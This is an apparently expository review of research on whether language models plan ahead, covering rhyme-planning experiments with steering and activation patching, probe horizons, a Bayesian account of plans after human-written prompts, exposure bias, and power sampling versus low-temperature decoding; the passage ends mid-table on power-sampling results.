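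Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of lead-up needs its own mechanism. They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to learn it, because the model never has to continue from a wrong article, as it would in reinforcement learning on its own output. They didn't train models to test this idea, and when they compared the chat-tuned Qwen3 models with the base versions, neither kind did better overall. Base models chose "an" correctly more often, while chat-tuned models did better at "is".

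### Which position holds the rhyme?

A much more generous estimate of planning comes from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan to some extent. Their method needs no transcoder. They averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state while the model was running:

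$$\tilde h = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar h_{\text{old rhyme}}).$$

Changing a model's internal signals to alter its output is called steering. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 favored the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward words that rhyme with "rain", it favored "enduring sun and rain" instead. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model tested, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

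On its own, this is weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line is the word the model has to rhyme with, so steering there is much like replacing that word with another. A model that wrote its line without planning and looked back at the first line only when it had to produce the rhyme would respond the same way.

The test for backward planning is more informative. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If "And stood for years, enduring every" had been leading up to a rhyme with "brick", the model should return to that sound more often than chance even with "brick" deleted. All 23 models did so. Steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Subject matter may account for part of this, because the steering vector could carry a topic along with a sound.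 Lines that end in "pain" or "rain" are likely to be about different things from lines that end in "sick" or "trick". The researchers replaced training lines where a single ending word dominated, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

*Where's the Plan?* concentrates on the line break, where there is no rhyme word for the model to read. Its main method is activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in either "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear". The researchers copied the hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the result rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched in some of the 14 models when they patched every layer at one position:

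| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model made substantial use of the line break. Control patches, taken from an unrelated sentence or filled with zeros, almost never produced the target rhyme. Yet in the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. In the Gemma family, this was true at every size. More models therefore had a readable signal at the line break than had one with a measurable effect on the rhyme.

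However, a model that doesn't use the signal at the line break can still get the rhyme from another position. Qwen3 and Llama 3 get it from the last word of the first line, as the high numbers in the middle column show, so the copy at the line break may be redundant. An unused signal at one position is therefore poor evidence that a model is short-sighted.

Gemma 3 seems to use both the last word and the line break to plan its rhymes. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word's influence dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the line break's rose until patching it switched the rhyme 63% of the time. Changing only what five attention heads carried from the last word to the line break switched it 57% of the time. This traces the plan's movement unusually precisely, but the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the peak ranged from 40%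 to 90% across them. Maar and colleagues got a compatible result by blocking attention in the same model. It could still plan its rhymes when they blocked attention to just the last word or just the line break, but did badly when they blocked both.

### Plans that compete

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set stricter conditions and applied them to a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They require a feature that directly promotes a later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one token between the next token and the later one, and it must remove the later token from the output.

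Given the line about the carrot, this model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the conditions. The features that promote "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write the word, so it had apparently improvised where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Of 60 short Python tasks that the model solved, however, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. They set aside cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or where suppression turned the output into nonsense.

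One of the planned tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket where it would otherwise have written a comma and the sorting rule. The model therefore wrote the comma partly because of a number that was still eight tokens away.

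The researchers also ran the base version of the model, which solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. One of its failures involved the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid and have the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula, but also for a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect one. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

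Although this is only one example, it suggests that whether a signal is too weak, as opposed to unused, depends on what else the network is promoting at the time. The plan for the correct formula was strong enough to produce the right answer once the competing plan was gone. In the "an accountant" example, the competing signal was the model's general preference for "a".

### How large does a model have to be?

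At first sight these findings on model size are hard to reconcile:

| Work | Smallest model with evidence of planning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 1 billion | Steering changes the ending and the words before it |
| Nainani and colleagues | 2 billion, on some coding tasks | Suppressing a feature changes the next token and later ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 4 billion in part, 14 billion reliably | Features for a noun affect the article |
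| *Where's the Plan?* | 27 billion, in one family | Patching the line break changes the rhyme |

The first and last rows differ mostly in how they define planning. Maar and colleagues and *Where's the Plan?* agree on what happens at each position, but disagree on whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, and found a pronounced effect only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *Where's the Plan?* repeated its main comparison with steering instead of patching and found the same pattern. Size alone can't explain the effect at the line break, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 shows it and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't.

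Definitions also matter for the article task, which has no intermediate token between "an" and "accountant" for an intervention to change. Taken literally, the conditions of Nainani and colleagues would therefore exclude Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence but allow the comma in the sorting task.

Differences in method explain more of the disagreement over articles. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", and found that the balance of "an" and "a" shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. In the other experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 always chose "a". These results can both be true. If steering raised the probability of "an" from 5% to 15%, the change would be visible over many sampled answers, but "a" would still be the model's first choice. Maar and colleagues also used easier questions, keeping only those that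 at least two of three small models could answer, and began each prompt with two solved examples, one for each article.

A steering vector computed from questions whose answer is "an elephant" might also contain "an" as well as "elephant", and so could change the article without any planning. Maar and colleagues checked for a similar problem in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using a question about how many keys remain when 4 out of 7 are lost. Steering toward an answer of one made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. They report no such check for the smallest models, where the claim of planning is most surprising.

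The disagreement over couplets is harder to explain, because both groups tested Qwen3 models and both examined the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues hid the first line when they tested whether the second led to the rhyme, so the model could use only the second. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where the model could retrieve the rhyme directly, so a helpful lead-up would matter less. But their models found the new rhyme only about 40% of the time at best, so a good lead-up could still have helped substantially. Most plausibly, Qwen3 adapts its lines a little, enough to detect in averages over thousands of couplets but too little to make a given rhyme much easier to reach.

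The information a model carries forward may also limit how much it can prepare. Maar and colleagues tried steering two Gemma models toward one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter one, which was less than the effect of steering between rhyme sounds. The smaller model therefore seems to represent the rhyme sound more strongly than a specific word. Thousands of different lines can end in "-ight", so a model can prepare little of the line until it has settled on a word. A word like "rabbit" restricts the line much more, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a comparison so that the line could end with it.

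## Does a human-written prompt disrupt the model's planning?

A hidden state could contain a plan and still fail to predict what the model writes later, if the model changes its plan. Yan and colleagues proposed this explanation in February 2026. They argue that human-written prompts are slightly foreign to a language model, so its first plan is unreliable and changes as the model's own text fills the context. If they are right, a probe may find a short horizon because the model later abandoned the plan that the probe detected.

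### A plan that changes as the text grows

Following Blondel and colleagues, they treat the probability of the next token *x* after a prompt *I* as an average over every complete response *s*:

$$P(x\mid I)=\sum_s P(x\mid s)\,P(s\mid I).$$

The last term is the plan, meaning the weight that each possible response has before the model writes anything. Bayes' rule divides it into two parts:

$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s).$$

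The prior, *P*(*s*), is how common a response is in tasks of this kind, whatever the details of the prompt. The likelihood, *P*(*I* | *s*), is high if this is the sort of prompt that usually precedes that response.

Models write differently from people, and Yan and colleagues cite research in which models recognized their own writing. They infer that a human-written prompt leaves the model less certain about which responses fit than a prompt in its own style would. If *H* stands for entropy, which is higher the more evenly probability is spread over the options, they assume that

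$$H[P(s\mid I_{\text{human}})]>H[P(s\mid I_{\text{model}})].$$

When many responses fit the prompt about equally well, the prior determines which one is most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt lists values near 50 and asks for more. The faithful plan is to continue with numbers near 50, and the habitual plan is to write numbers near −30. Their prior probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt in the model's own style might be 40 times as probable under the faithful plan as under the habitual one, which raises the faithful plan's probability to 8/8.8, or 0.91. If a human-written prompt is only twice as probable under the faithful plan, that plan's probability rises only to 0.4/1.2, or 0.33, and the habitual plan remains more likely.

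As the model writes, its own text makes up more of the context and the likelihood becomes sharper, so the probability of the faithful plan should rise from 0.33 toward 0.91. Yan and colleagues predict that this will be visible in two ways. Hidden states should predict later output better once the plan has settled, and the model's early answers should be biased toward the prior before it corrects them.

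On this account, an early hidden state would predict later tokens poorly because it represents numbers near −30, while the model ends up writing numbers near 50. But this shift would shorten the horizon only if its size varied from run to run in ways that the early hidden state doesn't reveal. Researchers train a probe on many runs, so if every plan moved up by 80, the probe would learn to add 80 and would predict the later numbers perfectly.

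It is also unclear why the plan should move toward the prompt. A model that leans toward the habitual plan will mostly write tokens that fit it, and those tokens are further evidence for that plan. Suppose the next token is a minus sign 90% of the time under the habitual plan and 10% of the time under the faithful one. The model then writes a minus sign with probability 0.63, which lowers the probability of the faithful plan from 0.33 to 0.05. Any other token raises it to 0.82. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by how often each happens, is still 0.33.

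The same is true of any model that samples at temperature 1, because of the chain rule. The plan becomes more definite as text accumulates, but on average it doesn't move toward either option. (Greedy decoding would be worse in this example, since it would always write the minus sign.) A steady shift toward the prompt is therefore possible only if the early plan is a signal in the hidden states that wrongly predicts what the model will write. Yan and colleagues do locate the plan there, but then Bayes' rule alone doesn't explain the shift.

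### Sixty guesses at a stranger's height

Yan and colleagues first tested whether output becomes more predictable as the model's own text accumulates. They prompted two small chat-tuned models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), to guess the heights of randomly drawn UK adults in whole centimeters. They ran each model 69 times, starting from a different height between 151 and 220 each time, and used greedy decoding to generate a list of 60 numbers per run.

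The researchers then used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, to predict later numbers from a hidden state. They measured its success with *R*², the share of the variation in those numbers that the regression accounts for. When they pooled all positions in the lists, *R*² fell steeply with distance, showing the familiar short horizon.

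Next, the researchers fixed the distance at eight tokens and fitted a separate regression at every comma. Since a comma and a space separate the numbers, eight tokens ahead is the third guess after the comma. *R*² rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen. They interpret the rise as a plan becoming more stable.

These high values are hard to trust because each regression had only 69 cases and 4,096 features for Llama or 3,584 for Qwen. With more features than cases, ordinary regression can fit even random numbers perfectly. The LASSO penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the paper describes no test on held-out runs. Shuffling the 69 target numbers and fitting again, as in the random-label control that Barez and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the fit is spurious.

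Overfitting would raise *R*² early in the list as well as late, so it can't easily explain the increase by itself. However, a fixed penalty has less effect when the target numbers are more spread out, so *R*² could also rise because the 69 lists diverged. The drop with distance is better supported, because the fit was worse at the longest distances, which leave the fewest cases and therefore the most room for overfitting.

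Another problem is that greedy decoding makes each list a fixed function of its first number, the only thing that differs between the 69 prompts. The whole list is therefore determined at the first comma, where the hidden state almost certainly contains that number. A low *R*² there shows that a linear function of the hidden state predicts the later guesses poorly, but it doesn't show that the model has no settled plan.

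The task also fits the theory awkwardly, because the Bayesian account predicts that the model will settle on the plan that follows the prompt most faithfully. The prompt asks for random people, so a model that followed it well would write numbers that are hard to predict from one another. An *R*² near 1 means the model is failing to do this.

### Lists that repeat themselves

A list can also become predictable because the model starts repeating itself. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a cycle of length *n* as a sequence in which, from some point on, every token equals the one *n* places before it. If the guesses settle into 170, 165, 180, 170, 165, 180 and so on, the third guess after any comma equals the guess just before that comma, which the hidden state at the comma is bound to contain. *R*² could then reach 1 even though the model was only copying.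 In cycles of other lengths, the latest number also largely determines the ones that follow.

Greedy decoding often produces such cycles. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. With each repetition, the model assigned a higher probability to the next token in the cycle. Two attention heads that promoted the repeated text reached full strength only after two cycles, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. Copying would therefore strengthen as self-generated text accumulates, just as planning is supposed to. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition reinforces itself more strongly when the model initially assigned the sentence a high probability, and greedy decoding selects likely sentences.

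Chat tuning seems to reduce looping, and Pythia models have had none. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several chat-tuned models. But models trained to write long chains of thought often looped at low temperatures, in 76% of responses for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for a related model with 32 billion. Even a chat-tuned model could easily get stuck when writing a list of heights, because such a list has far fewer plausible continuations than prose. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of their lists repeated, so the size of this effect is unknown.

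If loops are causing *R*² to rise, the rise could even be a sign that the model can't look ahead. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the path-star task in which the training text takes the correct arm 70% of the time and a step back to the beginning 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the correct arm out of five gives each one 14%, which is less than the 30% for the step back, so greedy decoding chooses the step back every time. The trained models did loop heavily at low temperatures on graphs whose first step was hard to learn, so their inability to look ahead made their output easy to predict.

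Similarly, on a competition math problem, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept restating one fact instead of solving the problem. When the researchers gave its larger teacher model the text from just before the loop, the teacher continued under greedy decoding without getting stuck. The text therefore didn't make a loop inevitable. The smaller model gave too little probability to the steps that would have made progress.

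### Numbers from a bell curve

The second experiment tests for an early bias, using a task with a known target. Yan and colleagues drew 64 whole numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and asked the model to continue sampling from the same distribution, without telling it the mean. After the model had written 64 numbers, they started a new prompt that contained only those numbers as examples and had it continue again. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven means. The table gives the average of the first number that the model wrote:

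| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 | 49.23 | 50.50 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 | 27.10 | 28.98 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 | 8.51 | 10.21 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 | −4.35 | −3.24 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 | −14.26 | −13.04 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 | −29.52 | −29.12 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 | −50.86 | −50.37 |

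As predicted, the first number after real samples was usually too low, and the following numbers corrected this bias. They moved back toward the target, sometimes overshot it, and then settled close to it.

The evidence that a model's own samples reduce the bias is weaker. For Llama, the difference between the two conditions is statistically significant at five of the seven means. The model started much closer to the target after its own numbers when the mean was 50, 10 or 0, but further away when it was 30 or −30.

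None of the seven differences for Qwen is significant on its own. But the first number rose in all seven cases, by about 1.2 on average, and seven changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about once in 64 times. Qwen therefore probably has a small downward bias that its own samples reduce.

Yan and colleagues emphasize that the number of means with a significant bias fell from six to four for Llama and from four to two for Qwen. Greater noise may explain part of Qwen's drop, because its first numbers varied more after its own samples at every mean, which makes a bias of a given size harder to detect. The original mean may also be the wrong target in the second condition. A model that sees only its own 64 numbers should match their average, which may differ from the mean of the distribution that produced the first prompt.

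Comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of human writing, because a random number generator produced the real samples and both conditions used the same human-written instructions. The model's samples may also have been less varied or more regular than the real ones, which would make them easier to continue regardless of their source. A better comparison would use a second model's numbers with the same mean, spread and amount of repetition.

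The correction doesn't require a plan for the whole list, either. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models asked for random numbers between 1 and 100 kept returning to the same few values at every temperature. According to *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o favored the digit 7 across 1,000 separate requests, even at a temperature of 1.5, but switched to other digits when its earlier choice of 7 was in its context. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's samples came closer to a Gaussian distribution when its earlier samples were in its context, but they still didn't match one.

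Yan and colleagues take the overshoot as a sign that the model knew the correct sequence from the start. But reacting to earlier numbers could also produce it, since a model that has written several low numbers may write high ones to compensate. A preference for certain numbers is a less complete explanation of the initial bias, because the 64 examples in the prompt should already have discouraged it.

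Both experiments use lists of numbers, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary text behaves the same way. Two findings give some reason to doubt that it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already planning toward "rabbit" before it had written any words of its own. Dong and colleagues' probes were also more accurate at the start of a response than in the middle, whereas the Bayesian account predicts a poor start and steady improvement. However, the way they chose their training examples may have contributed to this pattern.

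### Are models less certain after human text?

The whole Bayesian account depends on the assumption that human-written prompts leave a model more uncertain. Yan and colleagues didn't measure this uncertainty, although doing so would be fairly easy. The entropy of a model's responses to a prompt is the average of −log *P*(*s* | *I*) over responses sampled from the model, and the model itself gives the probabilities.

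In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. The branching factor usually declined as a model generated text, which fits the idea that a model becomes more certain as its own text accumulates. Chat tuning reduced it further, typically by a factor of two to five.

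To find the cause of the decline, the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. In another test, telling the model that an event had upset part of its plan also raised the branching factor. Unexpected text can make a model less certain, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a human-written request, which resembles the model's training text. The branching factor also declined when the prompt consisted of random characters, so the decline doesn't require the model to settle on a sensible plan.

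*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the opposite trend. When base models with up to 72 billion parameters continued encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs, their per-step entropy rose as they wrote. Their average loss on the corresponding human text stayed flat or fell slightly, although the two should match if a model is neither overconfident nor underconfident. Base models therefore seem to become less certain after their own text than after human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported rising entropy in GPT-2.

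A difference in decoding probably explains much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 90% of the probability, while Cao and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution. Sampling from the whole distribution occasionally produces a very unlikely token, which Cao and colleagues suspect derails the text that follows. They also found that chat tuning lowers entropy, and lowers it too much in the largest models. The assumption behind the Bayesian account may therefore hold for chat models that sample only likely tokens but fail for base models that sample from the whole distribution.

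### When the model's own text is the problem

Researchers cite evidence like this rise in entropy for exposure bias, which is almost the reverse of what Yan and colleagues propose. Exposure bias refers to the complaint that teacher forcing never trains a model to continue its own text. A model that writes "a accountant" must continue from a phrase that rarely occurred in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake. On this account, the human-written prompt is the familiar part of the context, and the model's own additions cause the trouble.

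In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on programming problems. They fed the model's solutions and the dataset's reference solutions through a frozen copy of the network and compared the internal features that each set produced. The mismatch grew with solution length. They note in the paper, but not in their blog post about the work, that some of this growth would occur even with a perfect model because longer texts vary more.

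Their feature-matching method trains on continuations of only eight tokens, yet it lowered the mismatch even for much longer solutions. The table compares it with two other methods on the programming problems (lower is better in both columns):

| Training | Feature mismatch | Loss on reference solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.361 | 0.338 |
| Next-token fine-tuning | 0.315 | 0.289 |
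| Feature matching | 0.258 | 0.207 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic tests | 0.442 | 0.774 |

Feature matching and reinforcement learning both train the model on its own text, but feature matching brought an improvement while reinforcement learning made the mismatch worse. What the training rewards evidently matters more than who wrote the context. Feature matching also improved the model's token-by-token predictions of the reference solutions, where exposure bias plays no part, so at least some of its benefit must come from something other than reducing exposure bias.

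He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the idea more directly. They gave a model the opening of a Wikipedia article, followed by either the real next passage or one that the model had written, and had it continue from there. Human raters scored the continuations from 0 to 5:

| Length of the passage | Quality after real text | Quality after model text | Consistency after real text | Consistency after model text |
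|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 words | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 words | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

When the model continued its own text rather than human-written text, quality fell by about 1% and consistency by about 3%, and neither gap clearly grew with length. Some of the difference in consistency is unavoidable, since it is harder to stay consistent with a worse passage. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a real passage, the model recovered as it wrote more. These results are evidence against the idea that small errors inevitably compound. But the model was tiny by current standards and the passages were short, so a slow drift over hundreds of tokens could have gone unnoticed.

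A model's own mistakes can do more damage in a long task that requires exact answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when that share was larger. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

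This design separates the effect of who wrote the earlier text from the effect of whether it was correct. The models did best with the correct history, even though the researchers supplied it. Writing the earlier text themselves therefore doesn't seem to make models more accurate, contrary to what the Bayesian account would suggest, or less accurate when that text contains no mistakes.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue the pattern in the context, or that they worked out each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Removing the history also helped models that answered directly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026)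 reports that models can reliably keep a written counter that increases by one at each step, so the difficulty of each step matters too.

### Can both explanations be right?

"Unfamiliar text" has a different meaning in each of the two explanations. Human text is familiar to a model as context, because the model was trained to continue it throughout pretraining. The model's own text is familiar as output, because the model usually gave it a fairly high probability. A human-written prompt can therefore be a normal context for a model even if the model would seldom generate that wording.

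A model can also become more certain and less accurate at the same time. If it makes a mistake early in a solution and then reasons consistently from it, the rest may be wrong but still easy to predict from the model's hidden states. A repetitive loop is the extreme case. So a planning horizon that grows with self-generated text would be compatible with exposure bias.

Yan and colleagues expect the output to follow the prompt more faithfully as the model's own text accumulates, whereas exposure bias would make it gradually worse. Output on their Gaussian task improved within a few numbers, while accuracy on the running total fell over many turns. An error matters less in the Gaussian task, because one low number does little harm to a random sample and later numbers can balance it, whereas every running total has to be exactly right.

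A model's training probably matters too. Developers often train chat models on the models' own responses, which should make exposure bias weaker in them than in base models. The height and Gaussian experiments used chat models, while the models whose entropy rose steadily were base models. Nobody has yet compared the two explanations on the same models and task.

### Experiments that could decide

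Researchers could first test the assumption about uncertainty by collecting requests written by people and having both the model and an unrelated model rephrase each one. They would keep only the versions that preserve the exact request, sample a hundred of the model's responses to each, and compare the entropies. The Bayesian account predicts the lowest entropy for the model's own wording. If both machine-written versions lowered entropy equally, the likelier explanation would be that they were clearer. If the human-written version produced no higher entropy than the others, the result would contradict the account's central assumption.

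The height experiment needs several changes before its rising *R*² can count as evidence of planning. The researchers would have to sample the numbers instead of choosing them greedily, exclude lists that repeat, and test each regression on new runs. They should also train a second predictor on only the numbers written so far. If the hidden state predicts the third guess no better than this second predictor does, it gives no evidence of a plan beyond what could be inferred from the list.

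For ordinary text, the method of He and colleagues provides a good template. A model could continue stories whose first few hundred words came from a person, from the model itself or from another model, with the plot kept as similar as possible. The predictions would be as follows:

| After the model's own text, compared with human text | Bayesian account | Exposure bias |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead a probe can predict | Further | No definite prediction |
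| Faithfulness to the original request | Better | Worse |
| Change as the passage gets longer | The advantage grows, then levels off | The disadvantage grows |

A model's own stories may be more predictable, so the comparison should use how close the probes come to the best possible score in each case. Adding deliberate errors to some of the passages would show whether any disadvantage comes from the model having written them or from the mistakes in them.

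Even a longer horizon after self-generated text wouldn't show that the model had abandoned an earlier plan, since it might not have had one. To test this, researchers would need to find the apparent early plan in the hidden states and strengthen it, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the signal for "accountant". If the model then wrote the planned text, that would show it had an earlier plan. If the output didn't change, the probe had probably detected only the model's first impression of the prompt.

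## Does the way tokens are chosen discard foresight?

Yan and colleagues generated their lists of heights with greedy decoding, which may have caused some of the repetition that looked like planning. The decoding rule could also explain short-sighted text more generally. Writing one token at a time, which people often blame, loses nothing by itself. If we sample every token at temperature 1, complete texts appear exactly as often as the network's probabilities imply. In the invented accountant sentence, for example, "an accountant" appears in 36% of samples. The chain rule guarantees this for text of any length, and Karan and Du (2025) start from it in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

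Plain sampling therefore preserves whatever foresight the network's probabilities contain, but adds none. Its practical drawback is that it occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which can ruin a long answer. Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math, on 500 competition problems called MATH500. It solved 49.6% at temperature 1 and 69.0% at temperature 0.25. Sharpening the probabilities clearly helps, but a low temperature sharpens each step separately, which can discard foresight.

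### Sharpening steps and sharpening sequences

A temperature of 0.25 applies a power of 4 to each next-token probability, while the power distribution applies it to complete sequences. To compare them, let *y* be a candidate for the next token, *z* everything that might follow it, and *α* the power. Before rescaling, the two methods give *y* these weights:

$$\text{whole sequences: }\sum_z p(y,z)^{\alpha}\qquad\qquad \text{each step: }\Big(\sum_z p(y,z)\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

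The first is a sum of powers and the second is a power of a sum. When *α* is greater than 1, they are equal only if *y* has a single possible continuation. Karan and Du use this comparison to prove that low-temperature sampling doesn't draw from the power distribution.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, isolate the difference. Since *p*(*y*, *z*) equals *p*(*y*) times *p*(*z* | *y*), the weight for whole sequences is

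$$p(y)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(y),\qquad \zeta(y)=\sum_z p(z\mid y)^{\alpha}.$$

Step-by-step sharpening keeps the first factor and drops the second, *ζ*. This factor is 1 if only one continuation is possible, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. The logarithm of *ζ* is a soft value, with *α* log *p* as each token's immediate score. At temperature 1, *ζ* equals 1 for every token, so plain sampling needs no correction.

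An example adapted from Ji and colleagues shows how much the missing factor can matter. Suppose a model starts its answer with either PLAN, which has a probability of 0.4 and one possible completion, or GUESS, which has a probability of 0.6 spread evenly over six completions. With a power of 4, step-by-step sharpening gives GUESS a weight of 0.6<sup>4</sup> = 0.1296 and PLAN a weight of 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 0.0256. Sharpening whole sequences leaves PLAN at 0.0256, but GUESS now gets only 6 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.0006. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

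| Text | Original | Each step sharpened | Whole sequences sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN and its completion | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.977 |
| Any one GUESS text | 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.004 |
| All six GUESS texts together | 0.60 | 0.835 | 0.023 |

The PLAN text starts out four times as likely as any other complete text, but after step-by-step sharpening, all seven texts are almost equally likely. Lowering the temperature has made the output less predictable, raising the entropy over complete texts from 2.52 bits to 2.80, close to the maximum of 2.81 for seven options. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* describes the same effect and traces it to early tokens that determine how uncertain the later ones are.

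Even the wording of the options can affect which one a model chooses. Shih and colleagues imagine a model that gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Two of the actions start with "tap", so "tap" is twice as likely as "close" to be the first word. Sampling each word at a low temperature magnifies that difference, and "close door" is almost never chosen. Applying the low temperature to whole sequences instead would leave each action with a probability of about a third.

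Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove that step-by-step sharpening and sampling from the power distribution can produce almost entirely different texts, even when every text has only two tokens. For example, suppose PLAN had a probability of 0.1 and GUESS had 0.9 spread over 100 completions. With a power of 4, step-by-step sharpening would choose PLAN about once in 6,600 attempts, while sampling from the power distribution would choose it more than 99% of the time.

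### Drafting and rewriting

Karan and Du avoid the impossible sum over every text with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that only needs to know how much more probable one text is than another. The algorithm starts with a draft *x*, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything from there to produce a new draft *x*′. It accepts the new draft with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^{\alpha}}{p(x)^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

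where *q*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability that rewriting *x* produces *x*′. If it rejects the new draft, it keeps the old one and tries again.

Suppose the current draft is one of the GUESS texts and the model, rewriting from the beginning at temperature 1, proposes the PLAN text. The first ratio is (0.4/0.1)<sup>4</sup> = 256, and the second is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which compensates for the model proposing PLAN more often. Their product is 64, so the algorithm always accepts. For a proposed switch from PLAN to GUESS, the product is 1/64, so the algorithm accepts only 1.6% of the time. With enough rewrites, the drafts follow the power distribution exactly, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

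Karan and Du used a power of 4, added text in blocks of 192 tokens, and tried ten rewrites after each block. They compared this power sampling with reinforcement learning on math problems, using a common method called GRPO. Besides MATH500, the tests included 164 short programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

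| Model | Test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | Code | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | Science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
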